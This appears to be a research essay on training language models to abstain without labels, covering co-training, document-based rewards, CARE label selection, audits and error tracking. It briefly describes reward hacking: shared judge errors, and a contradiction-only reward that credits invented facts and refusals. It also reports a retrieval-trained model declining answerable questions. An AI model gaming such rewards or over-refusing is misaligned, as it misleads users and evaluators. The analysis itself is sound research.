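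Better models may also be worse at exposing one another's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for shared developers and architectures. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it is still unknown how often the strongest models of late 2026 make the same mistakes.

The two-worlds argument still applies when more models are added, for any answer on which they all agree. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong out of more than 12,000, and on some of these they all chose the same wrong option. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that averaging across judges doesn't remove an error they all share, and that their disagreement doesn't reveal it. When models do differ, their answers have to be compared question by question. The simplest alarm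 in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) compares only totals, so it doesn't go off when two judges give each verdict the same number of times but to different questions.

### Co-training and its conditions

Co-training, a semi-supervised learning method that Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998, is a precedent for using a second opinion. Two classifiers learn from different views of the same examples, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to that page. Each starts from a few true labels and then supplies pseudo-labels for the other. If the two views are independent within each class, one classifier's confident mistakes act like random noise in the other's training data, so the other can still learn the general pattern.

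Language models trained on much the same text are not independent checks on each other. If two models both learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, each would confirm the other's mistake. Repeatedly exchanging answers would also make the models more alike, so their later disagreements would reveal less. A more cautious version would keep the second model frozen and use it only to decide which questions the first should decline.

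In the invented example of 100 training questions, the model was confident on 60 and wrong on ten of those. Suppose the second model disagrees with 40% of the ten errors and 20% of the 50 right answers. If the first model declines to answer whenever the two disagree, 40 right answers and six wrong ones remain, so the error rate among answers falls from 17% to 13%. If the second model disagreed with 90% of the errors instead, only one would remain and the rate would be 2.4%. The value of the method depends almost entirely on what share of the errors the second model disagrees with, which a researcher can't measure without labels.

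### Checking answers against documents

Documents can distinguish the two worlds, because an encyclopedia written in each would name a different capital. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses documents to reward a model during reinforcement learning. For each response, a search retrieves relevant passages from stored web pages, and a larger model checks whether the response contradicts them. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know", which contradicts nothing, gets 1.

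The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on PopQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science) as percentages of all questions. The percentages of right answers and of the untrained model's refusals are calculated from the reported error rates.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
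| GPQA, after training | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

Training cut the model's wrong answers on PopQA by 44.4 percentage points and its right answers by only 2.4. The paper's abstract gives the reductions in wrong answers as 44.4% and 21.7%, but these are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. When the trained model had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before, so training had not erased its factual knowledge.

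This is a much better ratio than the 1.6 avoided errors per lost right answer that label-free tuning gave Llama-3.1-8B, though the models and questions differ too much for a direct comparison. Chen and colleagues also don't report how many of the avoided errors were confident ones. The method probably works less well on those, because a question has no effect on training if every response in its group is "Sydney". The model learns from such a question only if it sometimes declines to answer it. Otherwise, it has to generalise from other questions. Fine-tuning on a fixed "decline" label for every question where the documents contradict the model's answer would avoid this problem.

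The check also gives full reward to an invented fact that the retrieved pages don't mention, because the larger model looks only for contradictions. It relies on reference responses too, since the stored pages came from searches that used each prompt's reference response as the query. Someone with only a list of questions would have to search with the question or the model's answer, and searching with the answer could favour pages that repeat the model's mistake.

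Other work uses documents to help a model decide whether and how to answer, but still judges the result with an answer key. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a search agent this way, with a larger reward for declining questions that it usually gets wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it got right fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

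Requiring a document for every answer can make a model decline questions it could answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues had trained to answer only from retrieved text. It correctly declined 89.7% of the questions it should have declined, up from 57.0%, but it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones. The benchmark also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge, which the training had taught it not to use. If documents are checked only during training, the model can still use what it knows.

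### Where to spend a few labels

Labels are the most direct outside evidence, but it is hard to choose which questions to label. Wang and colleagues study this choice for majority-vote training on mathematics in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. Their masking experiment had pointed to wrong votes as the main cause of collapse. They measure a label's value by how much it would change the training signal. For each question, they compute the standardised rewards of all sampled answers twice, once with the true label and once with the majority vote. The distance between the two lists is the corrective advantage gap.

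Computing this gap requires the label, so their method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier uses the model's hidden states, the spread of its answers and their lengths to estimate whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the most reliable majority votes as pseudo-labels. For the other questions, a second classifier predicts the gap. CARE requests labels for those with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of all questions, and discards the rest. Both classifiers learn from the labels as they arrive. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six sets of mathematics problems.

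| True labels for | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| A random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% chosen by answer entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All questions | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

With a fifth of the labels, CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between using no labels and using all of them. Part of this gain comes from discarding doubtful pseudo-labels. The random and entropy versions kept a majority vote for every question they didn't label, and they improved when the researchers trained them on the labelled questions alone.

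CARE would still miss the errors that matter most for abstention tuning. If the model answers "Sydney" five times and "Canberra" three times, the gap is 5.7, the largest possible for eight answers. If it answers "Sydney" all eight times, the standardised rewards are all zero whether the label is right or wrong, so the gap is zero and the question gets no priority. Ignoring a unanimous group makes sense in majority-vote training, where it has no effect, but abstention tuning would make "Sydney" a training target.

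Labelling the most uncertain questions has the same problem. In the invented example, the 20 most uncertain questions are all among the 40 that the model will learn to decline anyway. Labelling them may recover some right answers, but it can't find any of the ten confident errors. Labelling 20 questions chosen at random from all 100 would find two of these errors on average, and choosing the 20 at random from the 60 confident questions would find about three.

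Gilhuber and colleagues found that using simple active-learning rules to choose which images to label could overcome confirmation bias where random labelling didn't. One group of these rules, coverage-based sampling, picks examples that are as different from one another as possible. If it were used to choose which of a model's confident answers to check, it would pick some from every subject, which could help if errors cluster around particular misconceptions. Nobody seems to have tested this for abstention.

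### An audit of 300 confident answers

A small random audit can measure the blind spot even if it can't find every error in it. A researcher draws 300 questions at random from those that the model is about to learn to answer, and someone checks the answers against reliable sources. Suppose 18 are wrong, which is 6%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 300) = 0.027

or about 2.7 points either way. If the training set has 10,000 such questions, between about 330 and 870 of its targets are false. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks.

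If none of the 300 answers is wrong, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 right answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The error rate for any one subject is less certain because fewer answers cover it. With 30 answers and no errors, it could still be nearly 10%.

The sample must come only from questions that the model answers confidently. If the model is confident on 60% of questions, 300 checks spread over all of them would include only about 180 confident answers. The checker must also have evidence that the model lacked. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. An audit by a second language model without documents could therefore miss errors that both models make.

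Correcting the 18 errors would remove only 3% of the roughly 600 that the audit implies. A probe could be trained on them to find others, but 18 false examples are probably too few to train it well, and at a 6% error rate, collecting 100 would take nearly 1,700 checks. Training the probe on a dataset that already has an answer key, as Tan and colleagues did, takes less work. The 300 audited answers can then be used to test whether the probe works on the new questions.

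### Following the same errors through training

An audit before training shows how many false targets are in the training set, but not how training affects those errors. To measure that, a researcher needs a dataset with an answer key and must keep the key out of training. Before training, the researcher runs the model on the dataset and lists, say, 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. The researcher then puts half of each list in the training set and holds out the rest.

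The researcher then samples the untrained model again so that errors listed by chance don't later look like an effect of training.

Two copies of the model are then trained on the same questions for the same number of updates. One learns to abstain by the usual label-free method. The other is a self-distillation control, which learns to repeat its own answer to every question and has no refusals in its training data.

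| Harm | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | share of the 200 errors that the model still gives | the control |
| Deepened | change in the log-odds of the original wrong answer | the control, and the 200 right answers |
| Spread | new confident errors on questions outside the list | the control, and the untrained model sampled twice |

Log-odds are better than probabilities here because many of the answers start close to certainty. A rise from 0.99 to 0.995 adds only half a percentage point, but it about doubles the odds.

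Refusals complicate the measurement. Suppose a model gave the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 before training. Afterwards it declines 30% of the time, says "Sydney" 69% of the time and gives another answer 1% of the time. The fall from 0.97 to 0.69 is partly an improvement for users, who see the error less often. But when the model answers, it says "Sydney" with a probability of 0.69/0.70, or 0.986, so the odds of the error among its answers have roughly doubled. The researcher should report both the overall probability of the error and its probability when the model answers.

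If the log-odds of wrong answers rise equally in both copies, the cause is probably training the model to imitate its own answers, not the refusals. If they rise only in the abstaining copy, learning to refuse some questions has made the model more certain about the others. A third copy, trained to abstain with no loss on the answer tokens, would show whether the rise stops when the model isn't trained directly on its answers. With 200 errors, a preserved share of 85% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so detecting small differences between the copies would require a longer list of errors and several training runs of each copy.
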